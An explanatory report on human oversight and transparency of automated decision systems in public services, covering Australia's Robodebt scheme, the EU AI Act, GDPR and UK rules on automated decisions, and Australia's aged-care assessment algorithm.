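# Human oversight and public understanding of AI systems in government services

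## How public agencies use automated systems to decide about people

Public agencies in many countries use software to decide, or help decide, whether someone qualifies for a benefit, how much home care an older person receives, which claims an investigator should open, and what to tell a caller who asks about the rules. In this field, an automated system is any software that makes a decision about a person or helps an official make one. The official is the public employee or contractor who uses, reviews or signs off the system's output. The affected person is the one whose benefit, care, duty or treatment depends on the result.

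Most of these systems do routine work, such as adding up income, checking a date of birth or putting a file in a queue. Agencies adopt them because a large benefits office receives more claims than its staff could process by hand, and because software treats identical files the same way. But when a calculation is wrong, or follows a rule that does not fit the case, the system can repeat the error across thousands of people before anyone with authority notices. The usual proposed remedy is human oversight, meaning the power and ability of people to check, change, suspend or end what an automated system does. People disagree about what it should consist of and how much the affected person has to understand for it to work.

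### Three types of system

A rules-based system applies rules that people have written, such as an income limit or a points table. Davy, in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, describes a current example, the scoring tool that sorts older Australians into eight levels of home-care funding. A great advantage of such systems is that anyone with access to the code can read every rule, but they may still be unable to foresee the results. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, point out that thousands of intersecting rules can be more than a person can hold in mind, and that a rule can discriminate without mentioning any group. For example, a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment may exclude women who have taken maternity leave.

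A predictive model uses past cases to estimate how likely something is, for instance that a claim contains an error. Software, rather than a person, works out the link between, say, a recent change of address and a false claim from records of earlier claims. The result may be a formula that even its builders cannot interpret. *Essential Services*, a European Commission guidance page on EU law, describes a model that screens applications for sickness benefit and flags those with signs of fraud or inaccuracy. A case handler then decides whether anything is wrong, but the flag can lead to extra scrutiny, delay or suspension before that decision.

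Other systems generate text, such as answers to questions, summaries of files and draft letters. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about one person's application for care benefits. The case handler still grants or refuses the benefit and remains responsible for the decision, but the Commission places the chatbot under the strict part of the EU's rules because its answers materially influence what the case handler does. A chatbot that only retrieves facts from the file, such as the applicant's age, is not subject to those strict rules as long as the case handler must review what it returns. Generated text also creates a new difficulty for reviewers, because a fluent paragraph about the law may contain an error that they cannot trace to a source, as a patient reader could with a points table.

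Rystrøm and colleagues divide the field more finely, into hand-coded (their term for rules-based), glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic systems. They separate two types only where the technical difference changes what people can do, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect the logic. In their sample of recent, highly cited papers on public administration, 31% opened with one type of system and then studied another, and 41% drew conclusions too broad for the system they had studied. A claim that "AI" failed or succeeded in a welfare office is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which type was used.

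### The stages of a decision

Any type of decision about a person goes through roughly the same stages, most of them well before the decision reaches that person. For example, an agency may want to find overpaid unemployment benefit.

An automated payment system starts from a policy aim, such as paying people correctly. Software cannot compute "correctly", so somebody has to turn the aim into something it can compute. This is a rule in a rules-based system and a target variable in a predictive model. A target variable is the measurable quantity that the model estimates in place of the aim, here perhaps the chance of an overpayment. People use the word "objective" for both the aim and the quantity, which makes it easy to miss when the two differ.

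The agency then chooses data. It may use claimants' own declarations, along with records that the tax office or employers collected for other purposes. Next, it sets a threshold, the score above which the system triggers an action such as a review. The threshold often depends on staffing, though it can look like a technical setting. Suppose an agency can review 2,000 claims a month and sets the threshold so that reviewers get the 2,000 claims with the highest scores. If it loses half its reviewers and raises the threshold to match, 1,000 of those claims will no longer be reviewed, although nothing about them has changed.

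An official first looks at a particular case at this stage, if at all. The official may accept the system's result, ask for evidence, or override the result by replacing it with a different one. The agency then sends the affected person a notice. If the person objects, an appeal begins.

| Stage | Where a human can intervene | What the affected person normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Policy aim | Legislators and ministers set it and can amend it | The statute, public announcements |
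| Rule or target variable | Agency staff and contractors choose it; lawyers can test it against the statute | Usually nothing |
| Data | Staff can correct a record or reject a source that does not suit the purpose | Their own declarations, seldom the records from elsewhere |
| Threshold | Managers can move it or switch the system off | Nothing |
| Official | A reviewer can confirm, inquire or override | Perhaps a call or a request for documents, often with no sign that software took part |
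| Notice | Staff write the template and can add reasons | A result, an amount and a deadline, sometimes reasons |
| Appeal | An internal reviewer, a tribunal or a court can replace the decision | The procedure, and some of the agency's evidence |

The choices in the second, third and fourth rows affect the most people, but those people see almost nothing of these stages. An official who enters at the fifth row can protect one claimant from a bad rule, but the rule will still apply to the next one. An appeal has the same limit unless the agency re-examines the system when it loses a case, and nobody will appeal unless someone first suspects a mistake.

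### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, yet it went wrong at nearly every one of these stages. Centrelink, which pays Australian social security benefits, wanted to recover overpayments from people who had under-reported their earnings. It had the wages that recipients had declared, and the tax office had the incomes that employers had reported. According to *Automated decision-making*, by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, the scheme compared the two between 2016 and 2019 and raised debts from averaged income data. In effect, it spread a tax office total evenly over the period and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight, but entitlement depended on what the person had actually earned in that fortnight.

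In a hypothetical case, a person earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. They claim a benefit of A$600 a fortnight only when out of work. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$300. The person reports everything truthfully and is entitled to all of the A$7,800 they receive over the year.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
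|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual income | None | A$600 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | A$250 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$350 |

The year's income is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. That is A$700 above the free area, which cuts the payment by A$350. The system calculates that the person should have received A$250 instead of A$600 in each claimed fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a debt of A$4,550, more than half of the benefit the person legitimately received that year.

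If the same person had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, averaging would have given the right answer. But the method fails for people with irregular incomes, who are the very people likely to need an unemployment benefit for part of a year. It can also err in the claimant's favour, so the scheme could not be defended as a harsh but accurate way to recover public money. Someone who earned A$1,200 in each of 13 claimed fortnights and A$800 in each of the year's other 13, but declared A$1,000 throughout, was overpaid by A$100 in every claimed fortnight, and averaging would not detect this.

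A clerk with the payslips would have seen the gap in employment within a minute, but Davy notes that the debt notices went out without human involvement in individual cases. Recipients could not easily check the debts themselves either. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023) observes that the letters did not explain the basis of the debt, so people could not tell whether it was mistaken or unlawful and could challenge it only with great difficulty. To see the error in the invented case, the recipient would need to know that the agency had averaged their pay, and then find fortnightly pay records to compare with the average.

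*Robodebt*, an account by the Greens, a political party, reports that the scheme asserted A$1.7 billion in debts against 453,000 people and sent 20,000 notices a week at its peak in 2017. Other counts of the people affected are lower, but still above 400,000. The scheme's promoters had suggested it would save A$1.5 billion. According to the Greens, the official inquiry put its net cost to the Commonwealth at A$565 million after refunds and other expenses.

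Australia's Federal Court found the Robodebt scheme unlawful in 2019. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, then investigated it under Commissioner Catherine Holmes. The commission received 1,092 submissions, heard evidence from 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. It called the scheme a "crude and cruel" mechanism that was neither fair nor legal, according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society. It also concluded that removing the human element had been a key factor in the harm, as IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* notes. The system was rigid as well. Once staff had coded the rules, it would stay the same until someone changed them, according to a passage of the commission's report quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

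Another reviewer told to apply the same rule would have produced the same debts more slowly, because the defect, averaging, was in the rule itself. In its response to the inquiry, the Australian Government described serious failings in the public service and in the institutional checks that should have stopped the scheme long before the court did. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations about those checks. It wanted agencies to genuinely consult frontline staff when designing new programs, and to give those staff a way to report problems afterwards. It also wanted the department to identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to the attention of its most senior official, so that an appeal the department lost would affect more than one claimant.

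Two recommendations of Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission deal directly with automated decisions. Recommendation 17.1 asks the Commonwealth to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under this recommendation, people affected by automated decisions should have a clear path to review, and independent experts should be able to scrutinise the business rules and algorithms. Departmental websites should disclose that decisions are automated and explain the process in plain language. Recommendation 17.2 asks the Commonwealth to consider a body with the power to monitor and audit the technical aspects of automated decision-making and its effects on fairness, bias and ease of use.

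The government accepted, or accepted in principle, all of the inquiry's recommendations. The inquiry had asked it to consider a framework and an audit agency, and it agreed to consider both, as iTnews reported in *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Progress since has been slow. In July 2026 the framework was still among the government's stated priorities, according to Carolino's *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (2026). In September an independent member of parliament, Kate Chaney, introduced her own bill. It would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep a human accountable for them, according to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX.

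Such measures may not prevent another Robodebt. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney argues that the reforms under consideration protect individual rights better than the old arrangements and might also help prevent systemic harm, though this is untested. He thinks they do little about the deeper structural causes of such schemes.

### The European Union's AI Act

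The European Union has gone further in writing general rules, though the ones that matter most for public services do not yet apply. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels, from minimal risk up to a short list of banned practices. Public services fall mostly into the high-risk level, just below the bans. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim these. It also covers the ranking of emergency calls and certain uses in education, policing, asylum and the courts. Benefits and services are included because, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58*, people who apply for them typically depend on them and are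 in a weak position relative to the authority. Software that merely executes rules written by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI, so a copy of Robodebt might well not be covered. The duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to move that date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. Systems for public authorities that are already in service by the new date have until 2 August 2030, unless a significant change to their design brings the duties forward. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one standard as published and the rest as still in development.

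### Six positions

The debate includes six positions on what oversight and transparency should mean. The most familiar is that an official should be able to review each decision and change it. Others want one fixed rule with no override, because they fear that discretion would bring back inconsistency and favouritism. Supporters of institutional oversight want legislatures, auditors, ombudsmen and courts to control the whole system, both before an agency adopts it and while it runs. Someone who has received a debt notice may care more about getting an explanation of that one decision and a way to appeal it. Advocates of publication want agencies to disclose how their systems work, for example in a public register of the algorithms in use, so that outsiders can find faults that no single claimant could. The most far-reaching position is that the public should be able to help set a system's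 objective or refuse the system altogether.

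## The case for an official who can change each decision

Supporters of this position want an official to review every decision that seriously affects someone, with the power to change it before it takes effect. Their main argument concerns people whom a rule does not fit. Suppose a benefits office stops payments to anyone who misses two appointments without notice, and a claimant misses two because her child is in intensive care. The drafters could add an exception for a child in hospital, but other people will miss appointments because of a flood, or for reasons nobody has thought of. An official who hears the claimant's account can see that the legislature meant the rule for people who had stopped looking for work, and that she is not one of them. Software that receives only dates and attendance records cannot do this, because it has no information about why she missed the appointments.

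Predictive models also miss the individual because they score each person by what happened to similar people. If 40 of every 100 past claimants with a certain pattern of records were overpaid, a model will give the next person with that pattern a score of 40%. The score may be accurate for the group, but it does not show whether she was overpaid. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, warns that a pattern that holds for much of the population may not hold for a particular person.

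Reuben Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve what he calls individual justice. This requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. The argument does not depend on officials making fewer mistakes than software, because a predictive model works by generalising from earlier cases, and improving its accuracy brings it no closer to individual justice. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly argues that predictive algorithms used in court draw their authority from facts about populations, not from a careful evaluation of the person before the judge.

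A system that generates text could read a letter about a child in intensive care and recommend that payments continue. This somewhat weakens the case for an official, because the relevant fact can now reach the software. Supporters can reply that the state owes the claimant not just a correct result but a judgement by someone who can respond to her reasons and knows what it is to have a sick child. Solove and Matsumi (2023) defend a version of this reply in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They reject the common premise that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be better, on the grounds that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

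Someone also needs to be responsible for each decision. When an automated system sends out a wrong debt notice, the agency can apologise and a court can order repayment, but neither can identify a person who judged the notice to be right. Under Robodebt, no one made that judgment about individual notices. If an official has to approve each notice, a claimant, a manager or a judge can ask that official why they approved it.

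### Doubts about a right to a human decision

Some supporters would turn the position into a legal right. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) observed that European law had embraced such a right and that American law was moving in the same direction, although no jurisdiction had defined it precisely. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq examined the possible justifications for the right and found each inadequate. He proposed instead a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

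On this view, the claimant with the sick child has a complaint because the office got her case wrong. If a machine would get fewer such cases wrong, she ought to prefer the machine. Officials also probably never judge a case without generalising. An experienced officer who disbelieves a story about a flood is surely comparing it with other stories.

Supporters can answer that "better" depends on what is measured. An office could halve its error rate and still leave the claimant with nobody to tell about the hospital, and her grievance would not be counted in the error rate. This seems right, but it shows only that she must be able to reach someone with the power to listen and change the result, not that an official must look at every file, including the thousands whose owners have no complaint. The case for universal review needs another basis, most plausibly that some people would never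 think to complain and that a wrong decision would harm others before they could.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Jeremias Adam-Prassl (2026) is harsher, concluding that the right has failed to achieve any of the purposes people have given for it, from accurate decisions to individual dignity. He argues that the law should foster human agency through mechanisms that do not rely solely on a "human in the loop", a person who must act before an automated process can finish.

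### The European ban and the SCHUFA ruling

This position appeared in law before the current technology existed. As Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*, a French law of 1978 barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour solely by automated processing. A European directive extended the idea in 1995. Since May 2018, it has been part of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

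Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect, so most of the argument is about the word "solely". In their 2017 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". Article 22 therefore still applies when an official approves every score without thought. The authorities also read the article as a prohibition, which binds an organisation whether or not anyone objects.

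The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Public agencies will mostly rely on an authorising law, which must provide suitable safeguards of its own. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, need explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

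Companies could easily evade a rule of this kind by dividing the work. One company calculated a score and maintained that it had decided nothing, while a clerk at another company signed the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of this gap on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that a score can itself be an automated decision when the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The ruling concerned credit, but by the same reasoning, a contractor that sells fraud scores to a benefits agency might be taking automated decisions if officials rarely depart from the scores. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a score that an agency produces for its own staff.

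Regulators enforce the ban. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for automatically deactivating drivers whom its systems had flagged for suspected fraud or whose ratings were too low. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reported that the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, and there is no final judgment. The same article would also apply to a public agency that suspended payments in this way.

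### The UK's permission with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Under the old article, an organisation needed an exception before it could leave a significant decision to software. In most cases it no longer needs one, provided it puts safeguards in place. Article 22B keeps a restriction for sensitive data, so leaving a disability benefit decision based on health records to software still requires explicit consent or a legal ground combined with a substantial public interest.

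Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft dated 31 March, gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should be able to influence that outcome. The reviewer also needs discretion and authority to alter the decision, and enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The reviewer should also consider the data and factors behind the decision.

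The ICO expects reviewers to meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's decisions unchecked. The system's designers do not count as involved, since they did their work long before the case arose. Agencies should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

These criteria are not yet final. A new body took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced. In mid-November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. That guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Ministers can also specify by regulation, subject to Parliament's approval, which cases count as having meaningful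 human involvement. The *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) gives them this power for law enforcement decisions, and Article 22D gives them the same power for other decisions.

If a decision has no meaningful human involvement, Article 22C requires the agency to give the affected person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes this intervention, which the person requests after the decision takes effect, from the involvement in Article 22A, which the agency arranges beforehand. The agency normally has a month to respond to a request for intervention.

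The regulator argues for allowing automated decisions because they can be quicker and more consistent, and use criteria that an agency can audit and improve. It also thinks clear safeguards let organisations adopt automated systems with more confidence. The law firm Slaughter and May summed up the draft as offering some relaxations but "no free pass", and noted that the ICO's new examples seem to bring more kinds of decision within the rules.

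Defenders of the older approach can point to the Uber drivers, who lost income before any human looked at their cases. A right to ask for review also helps only people who know there is something to review. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a UK Parliament report, found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them and their rights. The committee called the law on AI as a whole "patchy and confused", and wants a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The ICO's draft meets part of this objection, since an agency must explain how to challenge an automated decision when it issues one.

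The change may be smaller for benefits agencies than for companies. The old Article 22 already let Parliament authorise automated decisions by law, so an agency with a suitable statute never faced an absolute ban. A gap in the new articles is arguably more important. As Samiul Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, the four safeguards apply only where no human was meaningfully involved. A claimant loses them once an official counts as meaningfully involved, even if the software's recommendation strongly shaped the result.

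An agency therefore has a reason to describe its system as only decision support. According to Inside Privacy, many employers described their recruitment tools this way when the ICO examined them, although the regulator's evidence suggested that humans were often not meaningfully involved. In the impact assessment for its draft guidance, the ICO (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations apply the test inconsistently.

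Samiul Huq would fill the gap with a much older duty to inquire. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, a minister had ordered a local council to go ahead with a plan for comprehensive schools because he thought it could not select pupils for its grammar schools in time. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate with the selection. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. The minister had not, since he never established whether the council could manage without the teachers. Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation has a similar duty to inquire into the facts of the case and into whether the system is suitable and reliable.

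The courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Samiul Huq thinks it is adequate, because the more heavily an authority relies on a recommendation, the more important the recommendation's reliability becomes to a rational decision. Under either view, a claimant would have to go to court to enforce the duty to inquire.

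### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice despite signs that it is wrong. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

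Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, examined the version of the EU AI Act's Article 14 that the European Parliament approved in March 2024. They call it a loose collection of items. One item, a stop button, is highly concrete, while another, understanding the system's limits, could mean almost anything. The article mentions only one psychological bias, and it requires overseers to understand the system's output but doesn't mention its input. That omission matters in a benefits office, where the error is often in the data.

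Sterz and colleagues propose that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Many philosophers require the first three for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. These conditions come in degrees, and how much of each an overseer needs depends on the setting.

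| Condition | What the overseer needs | Nearest match in the ICO's draft criteria | Nearest match in AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that really changes the system or its effects | Ability to influence the outcome, authority to alter it | Ability to override the output or stop the system |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the case, the risk and the ways to reduce it | Training, and attention to the relevant data | Understanding of the system's limits and output |
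| Self-control | Freedom to choose an action, and the attention to carry it out | Discretion, in part | Freedom not to use the system, awareness of automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests | None | Almost none |

The last row is understandable, because a law can hardly require an official to care. But an agency can shape what its officials want through the targets it sets for them.

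### An officer with 90 seconds

A hypothetical benefits officer reviews claims that a predictive model has flagged as overpaid. She has 90 seconds per claim, so she reviews 280 in a seven-hour day. Her manager expects her to agree with the model at least 95% of the time, which allows her at most 14 overrides a day. If the model is wrong about 10% of these claims, 28 of the day's recommendations are mistaken. Even if she spots every mistake, she can correct only half of them without missing the target.

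The official has causal power, since an override takes effect when she enters it. Sterz and colleagues distinguish a pseudo-option, such as a stop button that does nothing, from a real option that is merely unattractive. The official's fifteenth override of the day is a real option, but it is unattractive because it would count against her, even though it would protect the claimant.

The official mostly lacks epistemic access. In 90 seconds she can read the score and a summary, but she cannot compare payslips with benefit periods or call the claimant. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, fourteen checks would fill half her day and leave about 47 seconds for each of the other 266 cases, and she would still have to guess which fourteen files to open. Seeing the score also makes it harder for her to judge the evidence. Sterz and colleagues describe how people who have seen a high number tend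 to notice the evidence that agrees with it.

Her self-control is at risk because the work is dull and tiring. Sterz and colleagues describe someone supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles who has so little to do that their mind wanders. The officer has plenty to do, but she repeats nearly the same task 280 times. She may be attentive at the start of the day but be pressing "agree" without thinking by the end.

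The agreement target does harm mainly by changing what the officer intends to do. She is supposed to look for mistakes, but the target gives her a reason not to find more than fourteen. A conscientious officer might override the model anyway and accept a poor appraisal, but an agency should not count on this, particularly since the officers who do it would look like its worst performers.

Under the ICO's draft, her review would probably not count as meaningful, because she cannot take the relevant data into account and the target restricts the discretion she has on paper. The regulator took a similar view in 2019, according to the Data Protection Report (2019). Reviewers had to be confident that nobody would penalise them for an override. If they routinely agreed with a system and could not show any genuine assessment, the decisions might count as solely automated. If her decisions were classed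 that way, a UK claimant would regain the safeguards of Article 22C, and an agency in the EU would need one of the three exceptions.

It also undoes the argument from responsibility, at least for this officer. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, she is not fully responsible for the errors she lets through, although her name is on every letter. Overseers in such a position seem to feel this too. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of oversight that involved a drone crash, people who had no real choice thought they knew less and saw less connection between their actions and the crash than people who had a choice did.

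AUSPUBLAW (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have software read hearing transcripts and evidence in disputes over unemployment benefits, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. The stated hope was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation and either sign and issue the decision or revise it. If the referee revised it, the state agency would investigate the discrepancy. These investigations may reveal faults in the software, but if only disagreement leads to one, signing is the easier course. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after an override may leave a result alone when they feel unable to justify changing it.

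The agency could easily make some repairs, such as dropping the target or hiding the score until the officer has formed her own view. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into job design, recommends stimulating tasks, autonomy and a role in which overseers see their contribution as meaningful. Giving officers enough time would be harder. At 15 minutes a case, the day's 280 files would take 70 hours, or ten officers instead of one. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a tool could select the outputs most in need of review. Under the ICO's draft, however, the cases that nobody reviewed would be solely automated. If an agency accepted this and gave those claimants the Article 22C safeguards, its officials would see only the cases that the tool had selected or that a claimant had disputed.

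## The case for one fixed rule with no override

If an agency gives its officers the time and freedom to change a system's results, two officers may decide the same case differently. Supporters of a fixed rule think this inconsistency is worse than an occasional result that fits someone badly. In their view, the legislature or the agency should write the rule, software should apply it, and nobody should override the result in an individual case. An official who thinks the rule is wrong should try to get it changed for everyone.

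### Arguments for less discretion

Officials often disagree even when they apply the same law to the same kind of evidence. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, studied applications for Social Security Disability Insurance, an American benefit for people whose health prevents them from working. Some examiners allowed far more claims than others, although chance largely determined which examiner an applicant got. The study estimated that for 23% of applicants, a lenient examiner would have allowed the claim and a strict one would have refused it. This does not show which examiners were right, but if two examiners would decide the same file differently, at least one is mistaken unless the law permits both answers.

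Discretion may also favour people who are good at asking. Suppose two women of 84 have the same arthritis and trouble with stairs. One has a daughter, a nurse, who sits in on the assessment and describes the problem in clinical terms. The other lives alone and says she manages. If the assessor can adjust the result, the first woman is more likely to get an adjustment, though the second may need the help more.

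When the budget is fixed, an adjustment in one person's favor leaves less money for others. The assessor meets the person who gains but never the people who wait longer as a result, while the person who writes the rule has to consider both.

Even skilled officials can do more harm than good by overriding an accurate rule, because most of the results they might change are already right. For example, officials who correct 60% of the wrong results but mistakenly change 5% of the right ones would add more errors than they remove if the rule were right in more than about 92% of cases.

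| | Rule right in 95% of cases | Rule right in 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results before review | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong results that officials correct | 30 | 120 |
| Right results that officials spoil | 48 | 40 |
| Wrong results after review | 68 | 120 |

Overrides by the same officials add 18 mistakes to the better rule and remove 80 from the worse one. So whether an agency should forbid overrides depends partly on how often its rule is wrong.

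A written rule is also easier to inspect than a hunch. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. An official who refuses a claim out of prejudice can give some other reason, and may sincerely believe it. An algorithm's builders have to specify what it predicts, which facts it uses and which past cases it learns from, and an investigator can examine each choice. The investigator can also run the same file twice, changing only the applicant's sex or postcode, and compare the results. This test would not work on a human assessor, who would remember the first file. The paper stresses that the law must make organisations keep the records and let investigators examine them. Outsiders cannot check a secret rule for bias, even if it is as consistent as a public one.

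Critics reply that a rule is consistent only about the facts it uses. Two people can give identical answers on a form but differ in a way that matters. For example, one may have missed her appointments because her child was in intensive care. Supporters can accept this and still think such cases are rarer than arbitrary differences between officials' decisions. Australia has recently based a large public service on this empirical claim.

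### How answers become a funding level

Since 1 November 2025, Australia has used the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire with algorithms attached, to decide how much government-funded care older people receive at home under the Support at Home program. A trained assessor visits or calls the person and records details of their health, mobility and circumstances (Liao, *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*). One algorithm then sets the funding level. A separate one sets the priority category (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026).

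Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law explain the funding algorithm in outline. It has three layers:

1. The first identifies what the person can do, such as whether they can wash without help.
2. The second considers how well the person's needs are already being met.
3. The third adds "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and similar support.

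Suppose two men both need help with showering and cooking. One lives with a daughter who helps him with both, and the other lives alone. They are alike in the first layer but differ in the second. If the man who lives alone also has a condition that counts as a compounding factor, the third layer may raise his level further.

The assessor still exercises judgement while filling in the answers. The IAT contains 11 standard, clinically validated tests of things like mobility and cognition, and the assessor uses the ones the case requires. The algorithm then assigns the person to one of eight Support at Home levels or to a separate home support program, or classifies them as ineligible for ongoing help.

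Mable's *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a guide from a care provider platform, gives annual budgets from A$10,731 at Level 1 to A$78,106 at Level 8, at November 2025 rates. Moving up one level adds between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. If assessors used their discretion to move 10,000 people from Level 3 to Level 4, it would cost an extra A$77 million a year, equal to the budgets of about 3,500 other people at Level 3.

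ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from Australia's national audit office, describes the algorithm as rules-based. This is accurate in that the formula is fixed, so the same answers always give the same level. But the third layer consists of regression equations, which statisticians fit to data. Readers can see from such an equation how much weight a factor gets, but not whether that weight is justified.

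A human official, called an assessment delegate, still formally makes the decision by approving the level under section 78 of the Aged Care Act, but must follow the criteria in the accompanying Aged Care Rules. Under the UK regulator's draft criteria, this would probably count as a solely automated decision, since the delegate has no authority to choose another level.

### How assessors lost the override

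Liao reports that early departmental guidance had promised assessors an override. The department withdrew it for ongoing home support in a new edition of the assessment manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the new system began. In its talking points for that day, the department told assessment organisations that assessors could depart from the IAT's result only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. An assessor who recommended ongoing home support had to accept the level the algorithm produced. The department made no exception for First Nations people, though it encouraged assessors to use culturally appropriate instruments.

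The software still had an override function, which prompted the assessor for a reason. The department told assessors not to use it to move someone from, say, Level 3 to Level 4. It planned to monitor overrides and raise any that broke the new guidance with the assessors' employers.

The department's legal explanation was that the criteria for each level, set out in section 81-10 of the Rules, left no room for a level other than the one the IAT produced. This gives assessors a good reason to comply, but it hardly explains why the government wanted such a rule, since the government writes the Rules. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Consultation draft Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025) already had a section on classification criteria and another on compounding factors in April 2025, more than six months before the manual changed.

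Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that the Albanese Government decided to remove the override, and that officials admitted there had been no consultation on the final algorithm. Liao reports that a Senate hearing also revealed that nobody had consulted care providers or consumer advocates before the removal. The Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* cites released emails in which the department warned the aged care minister, Sam Rae, three days before the start that assessors would have no power to override. The petition is a campaign document, but its account fits the department's own papers, which show staff preparing "dot points on override" in mid-October.

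Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the IAT to Robodebt. Both leave officials unable to correct a result they believe is wrong. But Robodebt raised debts by a method that the law did not allow, whereas the Rules prescribe the IAT's criteria. An older person would therefore find it harder to have the whole IAT system declared unlawful, even if its levels were badly wrong.

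### The department's defence

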